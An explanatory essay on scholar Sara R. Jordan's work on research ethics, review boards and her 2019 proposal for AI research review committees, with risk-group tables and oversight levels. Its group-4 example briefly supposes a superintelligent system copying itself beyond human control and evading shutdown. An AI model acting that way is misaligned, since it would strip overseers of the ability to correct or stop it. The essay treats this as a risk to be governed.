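# Sara R. Jordan's work on research ethics and the review of AI research

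## Education and university posts, 2002 to 2019

Sara R. Jordan is a scholar of public administration, the study of how public bodies work and how they ought to work. She has written on the ethics of officials, on the university committees that review research on people, and, from the late 2010s, on how artificial intelligence research might be similarly reviewed. In *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* (2019), she observed that people who called for such a committee had not yet seriously considered its design, and she proposed a design. In January 2020 she joined the Future of Privacy Forum, a Washington think tank on data protection and emerging technology.

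Jordan came to AI governance from the study of bureaucracies and research committees, whereas many who write about it trained in computing or law. She asks the questions about AI review that a student of government would ask about any public body: who sits on it, what it may decide, whose interests it serves and why anyone should accept its rulings. She had been working on general versions of the last two questions since graduate school.

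### Career to 2019

According to her CV, Jordan earned a BA at the University of South Florida in 2002 and then did graduate work at Virginia Tech's Center for Public Administration and Policy until spring 2004. She finished her doctorate at Texas A&M University in 2007 and that year joined the Department of Politics and Public Administration at the University of Hong Kong, where she stayed until 2013.

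Research ethics became one of her subjects in Hong Kong. By 2011 she was an assistant professor in both her department and the university's Graduate School, and she listed her research interests as the civil service and research ethics. Both concern people who hold discretion over others and work under professional rules. The University of Hong Kong's *Policy on Research Integrity* requires all researchers to be honest about their goals, intentions, procedures and findings. Such rules protect colleagues and the public, who rely on the results. People who are the subjects of experiments need a different protection, and Jordan's later empirical work dealt largely with the committees meant to provide it.

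She held a visiting post at Miami from 2013 to 2014, and her CV also lists a summer lectureship in Hawai'i. In August 2014 she joined the faculty of the Virginia Tech center where she had been a student ten years earlier, and she stayed until December 2019. She taught ethics, statistics and global governance there, according to *Sara Jordan*, a speaker biography from the market research firm Forrester. Her research by then included natural language processing (the handling of human language by computers) and whether ethics training in government and non-profit organisations works.

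Jordan began working on AI in these years, before she proposed a committee to review it. Some of this work was through the IEEE, a professional association for engineers that also writes technical standards. She joined its Global Initiative on the ethics of autonomous and intelligent systems and became vice chair of the standards committee in its Society on Social Implications of Technology. In 2018 the database trade publication DBTA introduced her to a conference audience as a specialist in data ethics who was writing two books. One was on loneliness, "ethical blindness" and anomie in the AI era, and the other, with B.A. Schuelke-Leech, was on "rogue engineers".

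Sources differ on her position at Virginia Tech. Her CV lists her as an assistant professor throughout, as does DBTA in 2018, while Forrester and the title page of her October 2019 paper list her as chair of the Center. Forrester associates the chair with the Arlington campus, outside Washington. Assistant professor is an academic rank and chair is an administrative job, so one person can hold both. She probably kept her rank and became chair at some point before October 2019. Sources also differ slightly on when she left. The Future of Privacy Forum's staff biography, *Sara Jordan*, dates her Virginia Tech years from 2014 to 2020, while her CV has them ending in December 2019. She started at the think tank in January 2020, so the two end dates differ by a few weeks at most.

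Her name varies too. DBTA has her as Sara Mattingly-Jordan, and anyone looking for her writing should search under both surnames.

### The public interest as a standard for officials

In her doctoral dissertation, *The public interest in public administration*, Jordan (2007) treated the public interest as the highest standard for bureaucratic action in American government and asked how that standard is formed. American law often gives officials only very general instructions for making a decision. Under the Communications Act of 1934, for example, federal regulators grant a broadcasting licence if doing so serves the "public interest, convenience, and necessity", and they must work out what that means for a given station.

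Political theorists have defined the public interest in several ways. One approach is to add up the gains and losses of everyone a decision affects and pick the option with the best total. That gives officials something to calculate, but a large benefit to many can then outweigh a grave harm to a few. Another view is that some things are good for a community whether or not its members currently want them, and that people with training and judgement can identify them. This view gives officials firm guidance, but it also lets them overrule the public in the public's name. Sceptics have included the political scientist Glendon Schubert, who argued in 1960 that the phrase was too indefinite to guide any official's conduct.

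Jordan argued instead that a standard that ranks above all others in a democracy must itself be formed democratically, through communication between citizens and bureaucrats. She drew on the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas for a theory of how communication could produce such a standard.

Habermas distinguishes strategic action, in which one party moves another by threats, rewards or deception, from communicative action, in which the parties try to reach an understanding and anyone who makes an assertion must defend it if challenged. Others can challenge whether the assertion is true, whether the speaker is right to make it, or whether the speaker is sincere. Suppose an agency wants to put a waste plant beside a town, and an official tells a public meeting that the plant is safe. Residents may ask for the emissions data, dispute the agency's authority to choose their town, or ask whether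 the official is really acting for the operator. The exchange is communicative if the official answers with reasons and would change the plan if those reasons failed. An official who withholds the data or buys off the loudest objectors may get the same plant built with less trouble, but without the town's agreement. Under a communicative standard of the public interest, that difference is decisive even if the two plants are identical.

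A German social theory was not an obvious guide to the American executive branch, so Jordan supported its use there by showing how much communication mattered to the American pragmatist John Dewey. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey defined a public as people who are seriously affected by dealings in which they took no part, and so have an interest in controlling the effects. He thought experts were poor judges of that interest unless they heard from the people affected. In his comparison, the wearer of a shoe knows best where it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to mend it.

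This is hard to apply in government offices. In his main statement of the theory, Habermas described modern administration as a system that runs on power, and he worried about its spread into areas of life that depend on mutual understanding. Making the bureaucrat a partner in conversation therefore asks more of bureaucracy than he did. Officials also know more than the citizens they talk to and keep the final decision. The people who come to hearings are seldom a fair sample of those affected, and an agency usually has to act before everyone agrees. These are reasons not to treat any actual consultation as proof that a decision serves the public. They are less effective against the weaker claim that officials who never had to answer to the people affected have poor grounds for saying what those people's interest is.

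That weaker claim also bears on research review, although the dissertation was about the executive branch. A review committee decides which risks researchers may impose on people who are mostly absent from its meetings.

### Essays on identity and legitimacy

Two short theoretical articles from the same period deal with the vocabulary of her field. The earlier, from 2005, used "language games" to examine public administration's "identity crisis". Rutgers (2017), in *Theory and Scope of Public Administration*, traces the crisis to a 1968 statement by Dwight Waldo. The problem, for Waldo, was that public administration borrowed from political science, law, management and economics without being a branch of any of them. He suggested that its members act as though they belonged to a profession even if, strictly speaking, they did not.

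"Language game" is Ludwig Wittgenstein's term. He held that a word gets its meaning from its use within a shared activity that has its own rules, and that philosophers create false puzzles when they carry a word from one activity into another and expect it to mean the same thing. In public administration, "efficiency" means one thing to an economist comparing costs with output and another to a manager trying to clear a backlog, and "accountability" means different things in a courtroom and an election campaign. Some of the field's disputes about what public administration is may therefore come from people using the same words under different rules. Clarifying the words won't settle the other disputes, since a department still has to decide whom to hire and what to teach.

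In *The Study of Administration and the Persistence of the Legitimacy Question* (2006), Jordan wrote that scholars of administration continued to rely on concepts such as legitimacy, often without defining them adequately in light of current and older scholarship. She set out the components of a proper conceptual inquiry, using legitimacy as the worked example.

Sociologists who follow Max Weber call an agency legitimate when people believe it has the right to command them, which a survey can measure. Political philosophers usually mean that the agency actually has that right. An agency can be legitimate in one sense but not the other, because the public may trust an agency that has exceeded its powers or despise one that has not. A scholar who does not say which sense they mean can wrongly treat a finding about public trust as evidence of rightful authority.

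Jordan's studies at Virginia Tech may have influenced her choice of topics. In the 1980s, scholars at the Center had published the "Blacksburg Manifesto", which defended career administrators as legitimate participants in American government with a duty to the public interest. Her early writing also examines legitimacy and the public interest, though using Habermas and conceptual analysis.

### *The Ethics of Public Administration*

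The dissertation concerned one country's standard for its officials. *The Ethics of Public Administration* (Jordan and Gray, 2011) considers officials who share no moral tradition with the people they deal with. Its premise is that governing across borders means managing people and resources and also the values that different cultures attach to them. Jordan's co-author, Phillip W. Gray, taught in the humanities department of the United States Coast Guard Academy and had worked at several universities in Hong Kong. He wrote on international political theory, morality in warfare and totalitarian politics.

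*The Ethics of Public Administration* opens with the field's orthodoxy, the "five E's", of which textbooks most often cite economy, efficiency, effectiveness and equity. Twelve chapters on ethical traditions follow. The religious and philosophical traditions include Daoism, Buddhism, Confucianism, Judaism, Christianity and Islam. The political ones are constitutionalism and republicanism, liberalism, and Marxism-Leninism. India, Africa and Russia each have a chapter. The last chapter returns to the word "global" from the subtitle and puts it in quotation marks.

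*Choice*, a review magazine for academic librarians, recommended the book to practitioners as a comprehensive historical overview. The book surveys twelve traditions in 426 pages, which leaves about thirty pages for each, and it has only one chapter on Africa, a continent with many moral traditions. But unlike a deeper study of one tradition, it can present liberalism, the tenth of the twelve, as one tradition among others. An American textbook would normally treat liberalism as the background to everything else. The principles that American research committees apply come largely from liberalism.

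### The boards that review research

Those committees arose in response to scandal. From 1932 to 1972 the US Public Health Service observed several hundred Black men with syphilis in and around Tuskegee, Alabama, without telling them their diagnosis, and withheld penicillin after it had become the standard treatment. Press reports ended the study, and in 1974 Congress passed the National Research Act. The act required institutions seeking federal health funds to have an Institutional Review Board (IRB), a committee that reviews research on human subjects, and set up a national commission to state the principles behind such review.

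The commission's Belmont Report (1979) named three principles. Respect for persons requires informed consent, beneficence requires weighing risks against benefits, and justice requires choosing fairly who bears the burdens of research. The Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies adopted together in 1991 and later revised, turns such principles into duties. An IRB must have at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution, and must approve covered research before it begins. The rule defines a human subject as a living individual whom the researcher interacts with or whose identifiable private information the researcher uses. Under the rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, as risks of the research.

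Two other committees work alongside the IRB. An Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC) reviews experiments on animals and inspects the laboratory's animal housing. Congress required these committees in 1985, after exposés of laboratory conditions. The Institutional Biosafety Committee (IBC) originated in scientists' alarm about recombinant DNA, which is genetic material joined from different sources. Researchers paused some experiments in 1974 and met at Asilomar, California, the next year to discuss safeguards, and the National Institutes of Health (NIH) issued guidelines in 1976. The guidelines now sort disease-causing agents into four risk groups, based on how serious the illness is and whether it can be prevented or treated. Scrutiny increases with the danger, so some experiments are exempt, some require only a notice to the local committee when they start, many must wait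 for its approval, and a few of the most hazardous also need NIH approval.

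## Studies of research ethics and review boards

While teaching in Hong Kong, Jordan began to study how her own disciplines handled research ethics. Political scientists and scholars of administration interview officials, survey citizens and run experiments on voters, so much of their work falls under the rules that IRBs apply. But journal readers can't tell whether a board reviewed a study unless the author mentions ethics review.

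### What journals ask of authors

Jordan's first evidence came from a survey she ran with Kim Quaile Hill, a political scientist at Texas A&M. For *Editors' Perceptions of Ethical and Managerial Problems in Political Science Journals* (2012), they adapted a questionnaire that an earlier team had sent to editors in medicine and the physical sciences. They emailed it to the editors of 112 political science and related journals and got 49 usable replies.

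Of these editors, 86% thought falsified data was rare at their journals, and 82% thought plagiarism was. They worried more about logistics. Two-thirds called the supply of reviewers a moderate or very serious problem, and 58% said the same of keeping manuscripts confidential, since a reviewer can often identify an anonymous author by searching for an earlier conference paper. Jordan and Hill suggested that professional training might explain why misconduct seemed rare, but also that faulty work may go unnoticed because political scientists seldom try to replicate each other's results. Their earlier interviews supported that suspicion, as none of the editors they spoke to had time to use the available plagiarism-detection software.

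Only six of the 49 journals required authors to document that they had protected their human subjects, while 17 required a replication data set. A second article from the same survey, based on 48 replies, reported that four of the 11 journals covering the whole discipline required proof of human-subjects compliance, which leaves two among the other 37. Neither prestige nor membership of the Committee on Publication Ethics, an association that advises editors on misconduct, made a visible difference. These groups are small, but the general pattern troubled Jordan and Hill. A journal could require an author to share interview data with other researchers without asking whether the interviews had been conducted ethically.

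Jordan next examined articles published in the top five public administration journals from 2000 to 2012, working with Phillip Gray, her co-author on *The Ethics of Public Administration*. Jordan and an assistant read each abstract for signs of surveys, interviews or experiments, then searched the full text for words such as "IRB", "ethic" and "committee". If the search found nothing, they read the methods section and the notes. They also accepted other countries' names for ethics approval, since a British author, for example, might not mention an IRB. Jordan and Gray concluded that authors should report approval more often, for the sake of replication, the field's reputation and the vulnerable people it studies. Wessels and Visagie (2015), in *The eligibility of Public Administration research for ethics review*, later found a similar gap in two international journals. About 60% of the articles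 involved human participants directly or indirectly, and ethical considerations were missing even from the research designs of studies that could have harmed them.

When an article doesn't mention ethics approval, the study may have had approval that the author didn't report, it may have been exempt, or no board may have seen it. A reporting rule would distinguish these cases, and journals have since moved towards one. Knott and Kostovicova link several journals' new requirements to principles that the American Political Science Association (APSA) issued in 2020. According to APSA's *Research Ethics and Transparency*, the journal that published the editors' survey now expects all its authors to follow the association's ethical guidance. Reporting can still be perfunctory. *Do ethics matter to researchers?*, which covers five politics journals from 2014 to 2021, found that authors referred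 to ethics fairly infrequently, and that when they did, they tended to cite board approval rather than discuss the ethical problems of the work.

### Research integrity in Hong Kong

*Research Integrity in Greater China* (2012) responds to a 2010 call by Zeng and Resnik for empirical studies of research integrity in China. It gives an update on Chinese regulations and misconduct allegations and reports two surveys in Hong Kong, which found that academic staff and research students knew about responsible conduct of research and viewed it favourably. We can learn little about the mainland from these results, because its universities work under different rules and pressures, and the article describes Hong Kong as "but one small part of China". Favourable answers to a questionnaire are also weak evidence of how respondents behave, since few academics would say they oppose research integrity.

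*Responsible Conduct of Research Training and Trust Between Research Postgraduate Students and Supervisors* (2012) reports a survey of master's and doctoral students. Those trained in research ethics tended to have less confidence in their supervisors' ethics and more in their fellow students'. Training may teach students to recognise lapses they had taken for normal practice, but students who already distrust their supervisors may also pay more attention to the training. The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

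Following the same students over time would help, but Jordan and Gray found this difficult in a related Hong Kong survey on supervisors as role models. They gave each student a random number to link questionnaires without learning names, but abandoned the system because many students forgot the number or left it off. If the finding on trust does reflect an effect of training, it matters for universities that rely on supervisors to pass on good practice, because students may be learning different things from the course and from their supervisors.

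### The case for exempting public service research

Jordan had pressed journals to ask for evidence of review, but in 2014 she argued that much research in public administration should not need the normal review process. She started from "quality improvement" in hospitals, where staff might, for example, measure how long patients wait, change the admissions procedure and measure again. US regulators generally do not treat such work as research that needs an IRB, because the Common Rule covers systematic investigation meant to produce "generalizable knowledge" and the hospital is only trying to run its own wards better.

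Jordan then compared this with government, where much applied work on public management and programme evaluation also asks how an organisation could serve people better. A study of why applicants abandon a benefits form resembles a study of hospital waiting times in its purpose and, usually, its risks, so boards that do not review the hospital study should not review the other. She added that the Common Rule already exempted certain studies of public benefit and service programmes. She proposed recasting that exemption in the language of quality improvement, which boards anxious to show compliance might find easier to accept, and supplied a checklist for researchers to classify their own studies. She hoped to cut the cost of reviewing low-risk work and soften some social scientists' hostility towards IRBs.

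Yanow and Schwartz-Shea (2016), in *Encountering Your IRB 2.0*, trace that long-standing hostility to the rules' origins in medical and psychological experiments, which they consider a poor model for interviews and fieldwork. The rules define "minimal risk" by comparison with the harms of daily life, but daily life is more dangerous for some people than for others, and reviewers may know little about the setting. Boards at different universities interpret the same rule differently, and some avoid topics such as sex or crime that no federal rule prohibits. A delay of weeks can also ruin a study of a protest movement that forms overnight. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea's deeper complaint is that scholars leave ethics to the boards, which then check for compliance with regulations. After a consultation across the United Kingdom, Kasstan and Pearson (2024) made a similar complaint in *Ethical committee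 frameworks and processes used to evaluate humanities research require reform*.

Defenders of review can accept much of this and still object to letting researchers decide. A scholar who wants the data is a poor judge of whether collecting it is safe, and outsiders can easily underrate the harms of social research. In Relias Media's *Behavioral research risks may not be life or death*, two specialists warn that board members used to medical trials give these harms too little thought. If a study asks a city's employees to describe their managers, for example, nobody will be physically hurt, but a leaked transcript could end a career, and employees may feel unable to refuse to take part if the managers have endorsed the project.

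Defenders of review boards could cite an experiment in which three political scientists, one at Dartmouth and two at Stanford, mailed 102,780 flyers about the ideologies of judicial candidates to voters in Montana. The flyers bore the state seal, which the researchers had no permission to use. According to Yanow and Schwartz-Shea, a Montana court found in 2015 that the Dartmouth researcher had obtained approval for a different project, an exempt one in New Hampshire, and that the Stanford researchers had ignored the review process completely. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea treat the affair as a sign that political scientists neglect ethics because they expect boards to take care of it. It is at least as good an argument against self-classification, because the researchers had in effect decided for themselves how much review they needed.

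The word "generalizable" also poses a difficulty for Jordan's argument. The argument works well for an evaluation that an agency commissions and uses internally. But academics usually publish because they think their findings apply beyond one office, and the more persuasively they say so, the less their work looks like quality improvement. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea also warn political scientists that if they disown the label "research", they could lose status at universities that prize it, and perhaps grants.

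The claim of low risk also needed more support. In their study of reporting, Jordan and Gray said they knew of no published comparison between the physical harms of medical research and the informational harms of social research, which occur when facts about a person get out. Jordan was then developing a scale for measuring informational risk, modelled on a method for grading the physical risks of medical procedures. Without such measurements, neither she nor the boards could say with much confidence which studies were safe enough to exempt. Speakers at a National Academies workshop, one of whom discussed exempting whole areas of social research, also urged boards to base judgements of risk on data.

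Her two positions are compatible if a journal asks for a study's review status and accepts "exempt" as an answer. Deciding who grants the exemption is harder. Yanow and Schwartz-Shea note that even "exempt" studies normally go to the IRB, whose staff confirm the label. A board could check Jordan's form in the same way with little effort. In 2015, federal regulators proposed going further by excluding some quality improvement work from the Common Rule and letting researchers determine their own exemptions with an official decision tool, but they left both proposals out of the final revision in 2017.

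### What counts as a "social" risk

Exemption depends on how much risk a study carries. International guidelines for research on people advise committees to consider "social" risks and benefits to society. Jordan and Gray (2017) set out to define social harm, social risk, social benefit and benefits to society.

To weigh a risk, a committee needs to know what the harm is, how likely it is and how bad it would be. For a drug, earlier trials may show that one patient in fifty develops a rash. Suppose instead that a researcher interviews people about drug use in a small town. A participant might lose friends or a job if neighbours learn of the interview. The published study might also give the town a bad name, which would affect residents who never met the researcher or agreed to take part. People call both harms "social", but a committee that doesn't separate them may respond to the harm to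 the town by asking for better consent forms, which wouldn't protect residents who aren't in the study.

Jordan and Gray concluded that the vocabulary raised more questions than it answered, and that only difficult empirical research could establish the nature, likelihood and magnitude of these risks. They advised reviewers to be cautious and to treat their judgements as provisional. This counts equally against a board that blocks a study over a vague fear for "society" and a researcher who assures the board that no such risk exists.

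Tapscott (2025) argues in *"Beneficence" and Its Discontents* that medical researchers broadly agree on what ultimately counts as benefit and harm, whereas social scientists disagree about this as part of their work. She examines the arguments over four real controversies and concludes that the disagreement can't be resolved, so a committee's approval reflects the views of its members and institution and does not certify that a study is ethical. She would therefore limit the authority of ethics review.

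Tapscott differs from Jordan and Gray over what boards don't know. Better data could show how often interviewees lose their jobs, but not whether it is a harm or a benefit when research exposes an incompetent official and ends that official's career. The Common Rule of the time took a side by exempting interviews with public officials even if the answers might damage their reputations. So Tapscott is right that no amount of evidence will settle some disputes about social risk. But many of a board's ordinary decisions involve outcomes that nearly everyone agrees are bad, such as a junior clerk losing their job after a breach of confidentiality. In those cases, missing facts are the main obstacle.

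Defenders of review also reply that a committee can be useful without having the correct theory of harm. *Beyond Criticism of Ethics Review Boards* proposes that boards engage with researchers through deliberation, drawing on Habermas's "communicative action", as Jordan's dissertation had done. This would be a lot of work for volunteers who already have many applications to read, and they would still be talking with researchers rather than with the people at risk.

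Harm to outsiders has meanwhile become a more prominent concern. SACHRP, the committee that advises the US health secretary on human research, discussed how far IRBs should consider risks to bystanders and communities in *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), and acknowledged that these risks "may be significant". *The Social Risks of Science* groups bystander risks with laboratory accidents and the misuse of published results because all of them fall on third parties. This use of "social" is narrower than the one Jordan and Gray found in the guidelines, and easier for a committee to apply.

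### Big data and the expert official

In 2014 Jordan also applied research ethics to government. She expected officials to rely more and more on the analysis of very large data sets, and she wrote soon after press reports that the National Security Agency was collecting millions of text messages a day. An agency that links tax, health and welfare records can learn things about people that an interviewer wouldn't dare to ask. The usual protections are poorly suited to such work, because many agency analyses don't count as research and the Common Rule exempted studies of existing records if the researcher recorded nothing that identified anyone. Removing names also offers less protection than it seems to. In the 1990s the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the Massachusetts governor's hospital records in a data set without names by matching birth date, sex and postcode to a voter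 list.

Jordan proposed three principles for officials who do this work: beneficence, precaution and refinement. Under beneficence, which comes from the Belmont Report, an agency would ask whether an analysis does enough good to justify its risks. Precaution means guarding against a serious harm before anyone has proved it will happen, for instance by keeping two databases apart until someone has tested whether joining them exposes people. Refinement comes from animal research, where it means changing a procedure to cause less suffering. A data analyst could apply it by using age bands instead of birth dates.

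Her list omits two of the Belmont principles, respect for persons and justice. An agency can hardly seek consent from millions of people whose records it already holds. But without some substitute for consent, officials could follow all three of her principles and never hear from the people whose records they use. Her dissertation, by contrast, held that officials and citizens must work out the public interest together.

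## The 2019 design for a committee to review AI research

Jordan moved from government data to AI partly through the IEEE. In 2017 she prepared a glossary for its Global Initiative, whose "ethically aligned design" project brought engineers together with lawyers and philosophers. An engineer may call a machine autonomous because it runs without an operator, while a philosopher may use the word only for beings that choose their own ends. Her article on language games had dealt with this kind of confusion. She also published an IEEE paper on risk metrics in 2019 and taught an undergraduate course on AI ethics.

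The Future of Privacy Forum published *Designing an Artificial Intelligence Research Review Committee* in October 2019, three months before Jordan joined its staff. Jordan found earlier calls for oversight short on design. They included law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission and Gary Marchant and Wendell Wallach's suggestion of a committee to coordinate the governance of new technologies. These proposals didn't specify who would sit on a board reviewing a particular project, whether it could stop the research, or how it would divide the work with existing boards.

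Her AI Research Review Committee (AIRC) would be a local body with about the same power as an IRB. It would ask what harm a specific project might do to people, animals, the environment or national security. It would not judge the project's methods or technical feasibility, or debate whether AI research is worthwhile. Unlike an IRB, it would consider long-range effects, such as what a finished system might do to the people who use it.

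### What she took from existing boards

Jordan took from IRBs the idea of a short, readable statement of principles, an AI counterpart to the Belmont Report. She also wanted institutions to formally assure the government that they would follow the rules, as they do for human research, and to list their projects in a public register like those for clinical trials. She argued that a register need not expose companies' trade secrets, since drug companies already register their trials and still protect their proprietary information.

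Jordan borrowed the role of veterinarian from animal care committees, where this expert has power over how a project runs. An AIRC would need what she called "robot veterinarians", people who work directly with AI systems throughout their life cycle.

Jordan's main model was the institutional biosafety committee (IBC), which was much less familiar than the institutional review board (IRB). She counted 1,362 registered IBCs in September 2019, compared with 11,913 IRBs. Scientists themselves had prompted biosafety review when the dangers were still unknown, and she thought AI research involved similar uncertainty. The IBCs' fixed categories also appealed to her as a remedy for the inconsistency of IRBs. She expected that inconsistency to be worse in AI because researchers are so unevenly spread across states and countries.

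Biosafety rules sort organisms into risk groups and laboratory precautions into biosafety levels, and the NIH guidelines specify who must approve each kind of experiment. Jordan developed AI versions of the risk groups and the approval rules. She recommended AI "containment" manuals to match the biosafety levels but did not write any. A committee using her design could therefore work out how much scrutiny a project needed, but it would have to decide for itself which precautions to require, such as keeping the system off the internet.

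### The risk groups

Jordan applied the logic of the biological risk groups to AI, with a parallel scale for autonomous systems such as vehicles and robots.

| Group | Artificial intelligence | Autonomous systems |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No threat to the decision-making capacity or welfare of people or animals. Example: a game that predicts how a player will do and adjusts | No such threat. Example: a robot vacuum cleaner |
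| 2 | Limited interference if nobody takes timely preventive or corrective steps. Examples: autocorrect; diagnostic software that leaves doctors less able to diagnose without it | Some users may come to depend on the system, but good remedies are readily available. Example: a car that drives itself but may need the driver to take over |
| 3 | Significant interference with decision-making, welfare or self-concept, so developers should build countermeasures alongside the system. Example: the emotionally imprinting robots of the film *A.I.* | Dependency is likely and some users may lose their self-concept; remedies exist, if only at an early stage. Example: a car that doesn't need the driver to take over |
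| 4 | Irreparable interference, with countermeasures a distant prospect. Example: a superintelligent system that copies itself beyond human control | Irreparable interference, including total dependence, with no known remedy. Example: a fully autonomous humanoid robot |

The scale mostly measures what people lose by relying on a machine. Jordan put autocorrect above a video game, which few safety classifications would do, because people who stop spelling for themselves may get worse at it. The same emphasis produces odd results for vehicles. Her definitions rank a self-driving car by how dependent its owner may become and do not mention the pedestrians it might hit. They also leave out discrimination and loss of privacy, unless a committee interprets "welfare" to cover them.

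A microbe usually stays in the same risk group whichever laboratory holds it, but software is harder to classify because its effects depend on how it is used. One language model can correct spelling, suggest a diagnosis and act as a lonely person's companion, which would put it in both group 2 and group 3. Jordan's scale works better if a committee classifies each proposed use, which her instruction to review specific projects allows.

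### From exemption to federal review

Jordan adapted each of the six levels of review in the NIH guidelines. The riskiest projects would also go to a federal committee, the F-AIRC.

| NIH level, with an example | Jordan's version | Projects it covers |
|---|---|---|
| IBC and NIH director approve: making a microbe resistant to a drug needed to control it | AIRC and F-AIRC review | Groups 3 and 4; deployment without corrigibility or "kill switch" mechanisms |
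| IBC approves and NIH reviews containment: cloning very potent toxins | AIRC reviews and F-AIRC advises, possibly with an IRB or IBC | Group 3: tests and deployments in open or loosely controlled settings; tests of kill switches in mature systems |
| IBC and IRB approve, with NIH review before enrolment: putting recombinant DNA into a person | AIRC and an IRB or IACUC approve, with F-AIRC advice before enrolment | AI groups 2 and 3, autonomous group 3: controlled pilots with healthy volunteers |
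| IBC approves before the start: some experiments on whole animals | AIRC approves before the start | Group 2: proof-of-concept tests with no human or animal interaction |
| IBC receives notice at the start: low-containment work creating genetically altered rodents | AIRC receives notice before the start | Group 1: for example, reverse engineering a system in a course |
| Exempt: buying genetically altered rodents | Exempt | Classroom demonstrations off the network; buying commercial AI to study it |

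The two lowest levels fit Jordan's earlier argument for exempting low-risk research from full review. At the top level, she would send a system to joint review if its developers planned to deploy it without corrigibility or without "multiply redundant" ways of shutting it down. A system is corrigible if people can correct it, which includes changing it or switching it off without resistance.

The rule is sensible for a powerful system but leaves two things unclear. She listed it beside groups 3 and 4 without saying whether it also applies to groups 1 and 2. If it does, a robot vacuum cleaner with a single off button might need federal review. She also joined the two conditions with "or", so a committee couldn't be sure whether a corrigible system with only one off switch would pass.

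Her example of diagnostic software, a group 2 case, shows how the levels would work. Suppose the software reads chest X-rays. Its developers need the local AIRC's approval to first run it on stored images, with no doctor or patient taking part. They then ask volunteer radiologists to read practice images in a laboratory, with and without the software. This pilot needs approval from both the AIRC and the IRB, and the F-AIRC must give its advice before the first radiologist enrols.

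Finally, a hospital tries the software on its wards for a year. The table doesn't clearly cover this trial, because its row for uncontrolled settings applies only to group 3. The committee could move the software up a group, though the software hasn't changed, or treat the trial as another controlled pilot, though the ward isn't a controlled setting. This gap is serious because the harm that put the software in group 2 would probably first appear in this trial, since doctors are more likely to lose their skills over months of routine use than in an afternoon at the laboratory.

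The table has similar problems elsewhere. AI group 3 appears in three rows, and the top one has no setting, so a committee could either send a small group 3 pilot to full joint review or only ask the F-AIRC for advice. There is no row for a volunteer pilot of an autonomous system in group 2. A grid with the risk group on one axis and the setting (bench, controlled pilot or field) on the other would fix most of these problems.

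The requirement for volunteer pilots also creates a workload problem. Jordan wrote that federal review was for major risks, perhaps those in groups 3 and 4, and she doubted that a single national commission could handle every AI project. But her table requires federal advice on every group 2 pilot with volunteers, including a test of a new autocorrect program.

### Who would sit on the committee

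An AIRC would have at least seven human members with expertise in AI design and programming, including one community member with no ties to the institution. IBCs need only five members, but at least two must be outsiders, so Jordan's larger committee guarantees less outside representation. She also didn't require an ethicist, a lawyer or a social scientist. These choices are surprising because her dissertation made the public interest depend on communication with citizens, and she warned in the 2019 paper that boards can fall into narrow thinking or serve powerful interests.

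As AI became more capable, the committee would add a member to speak "for" it. Jordan compared this person to the veterinarians and animal-rights advocates who speak for laboratory animals. Later, an AI system might take the seat itself, perhaps once it had passed the "Arkin test", named after the roboticist Ronald Arkin. A machine passes if it follows legal and moral rules at least as well as a person would in the same situation.

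The comparison with animals is weaker than it looks. A veterinarian can represent a dog's interests because there is good evidence that dogs feel pain and that some treatments relieve it. An AI engineer's knowledge of how a system works doesn't show that the system has interests, and neither does good conduct, which the Arkin test measures. Jordan offered no argument that AI systems have interests. The seat is easier to defend as a source of technical expertise, though the other members would already provide that.

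Researchers would submit a form describing the system, the people who would interact with it, its network access and security, and any ties to industry. They would also have to declare possible dual uses, meaning harmful uses of work done for good ends. Jordan's examples included surveillance tools and implants that alter soldiers' thinking, and she preferred that the F-AIRC handle such cases. A designated official would be responsible for the institution's compliance. Borrowing a phrase from an IRB manager at Texas A&M, she asked who "wears the orange jumpsuit", the American prison uniform, if research goes wrong. She left the question open, because a researcher, an official and a review board might all have contributed to the same harm.

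### The national committee she took as a model

Jordan modelled the F-AIRC on NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC). From the mid-1970s the RAC discussed genetic research in public, and it later examined individual proposals to put altered genes into patients. In April 2019 NIH renamed it the Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC). Jordan reported the change but then described NExTRAC as an extra check on risky projects.

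NIH (2019) removed the committee's roles in gene transfer and biosafety and asked it to advise on emerging biotechnologies in general, so NExTRAC no longer reviewed individual cases. NIH's director, together with the local IBC, kept the power to approve the most serious experiments. By October, one of the levels Jordan adapted was also out of date because NIH had stopped reviewing gene-transfer trials before they enrolled patients.

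NIH's main reason was that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already oversaw these trials. The RAC was also reviewing few protocols. According to NIH, only about 20% of gene-transfer protocols had ever gone to public RAC review, and just 1% qualified after the criteria changed in 2016. NIH took these figures as evidence that local committees could handle the reviews. NIH reported that some commenters on the proposal disagreed, because IBCs had relied on the RAC's public discussions for guidance.

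The duplication argument is weak against Jordan's proposal because no federal agency had general responsibility for reviewing AI experiments in 2019. New local committees would also need somewhere to send hard cases, as the first IBCs did. But the RAC's record suggests that a national committee should review only a small fraction of projects, and under her table it would review far more.

NExTRAC now seems to be defunct, though the official record is confusing. Abrams (2026), in *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report for the advocacy group Public Citizen, says the committee was terminated in June 2025, officially to cut costs. In September 2025, however, NIH's notice *Charter Amendments, Establishments, Reestablishments, Renewals, and Terminations* (2025) announced the committee's "re-establishment" and a meeting on 29 September. Members had learned in May that the committee would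 close, and a news report excerpted by the Center for Genetics and Society described the September meeting as their last. NIH probably revived the committee to finish a report on public engagement, which came out in November. The charter posted on NIH's *Novel and Exceptional Technology and Research Advisory Committee (NExTRAC)* page nevertheless runs until September 2027 and lists an annual cost of about $421,000, including staff, for two meetings and no case review.

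The local half of her model has fared better. Institutions have had to post the minutes of IBC meetings publicly since June 2025, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025) page. In August 2026 NIH released a draft policy to replace the guidelines that Jordan adapted. According to NIH's *Request for Comment*, the policy would cover all biohazards, strengthen IBCs and cut paperwork for low-risk research. NIH (2026) planned to publish the final version in the autumn. The draft keeps the principle she valued most, that review should match risk, but anyone who models an AIRC on the IBC today would need to check her six levels against the new rules.

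### Review boards in practice

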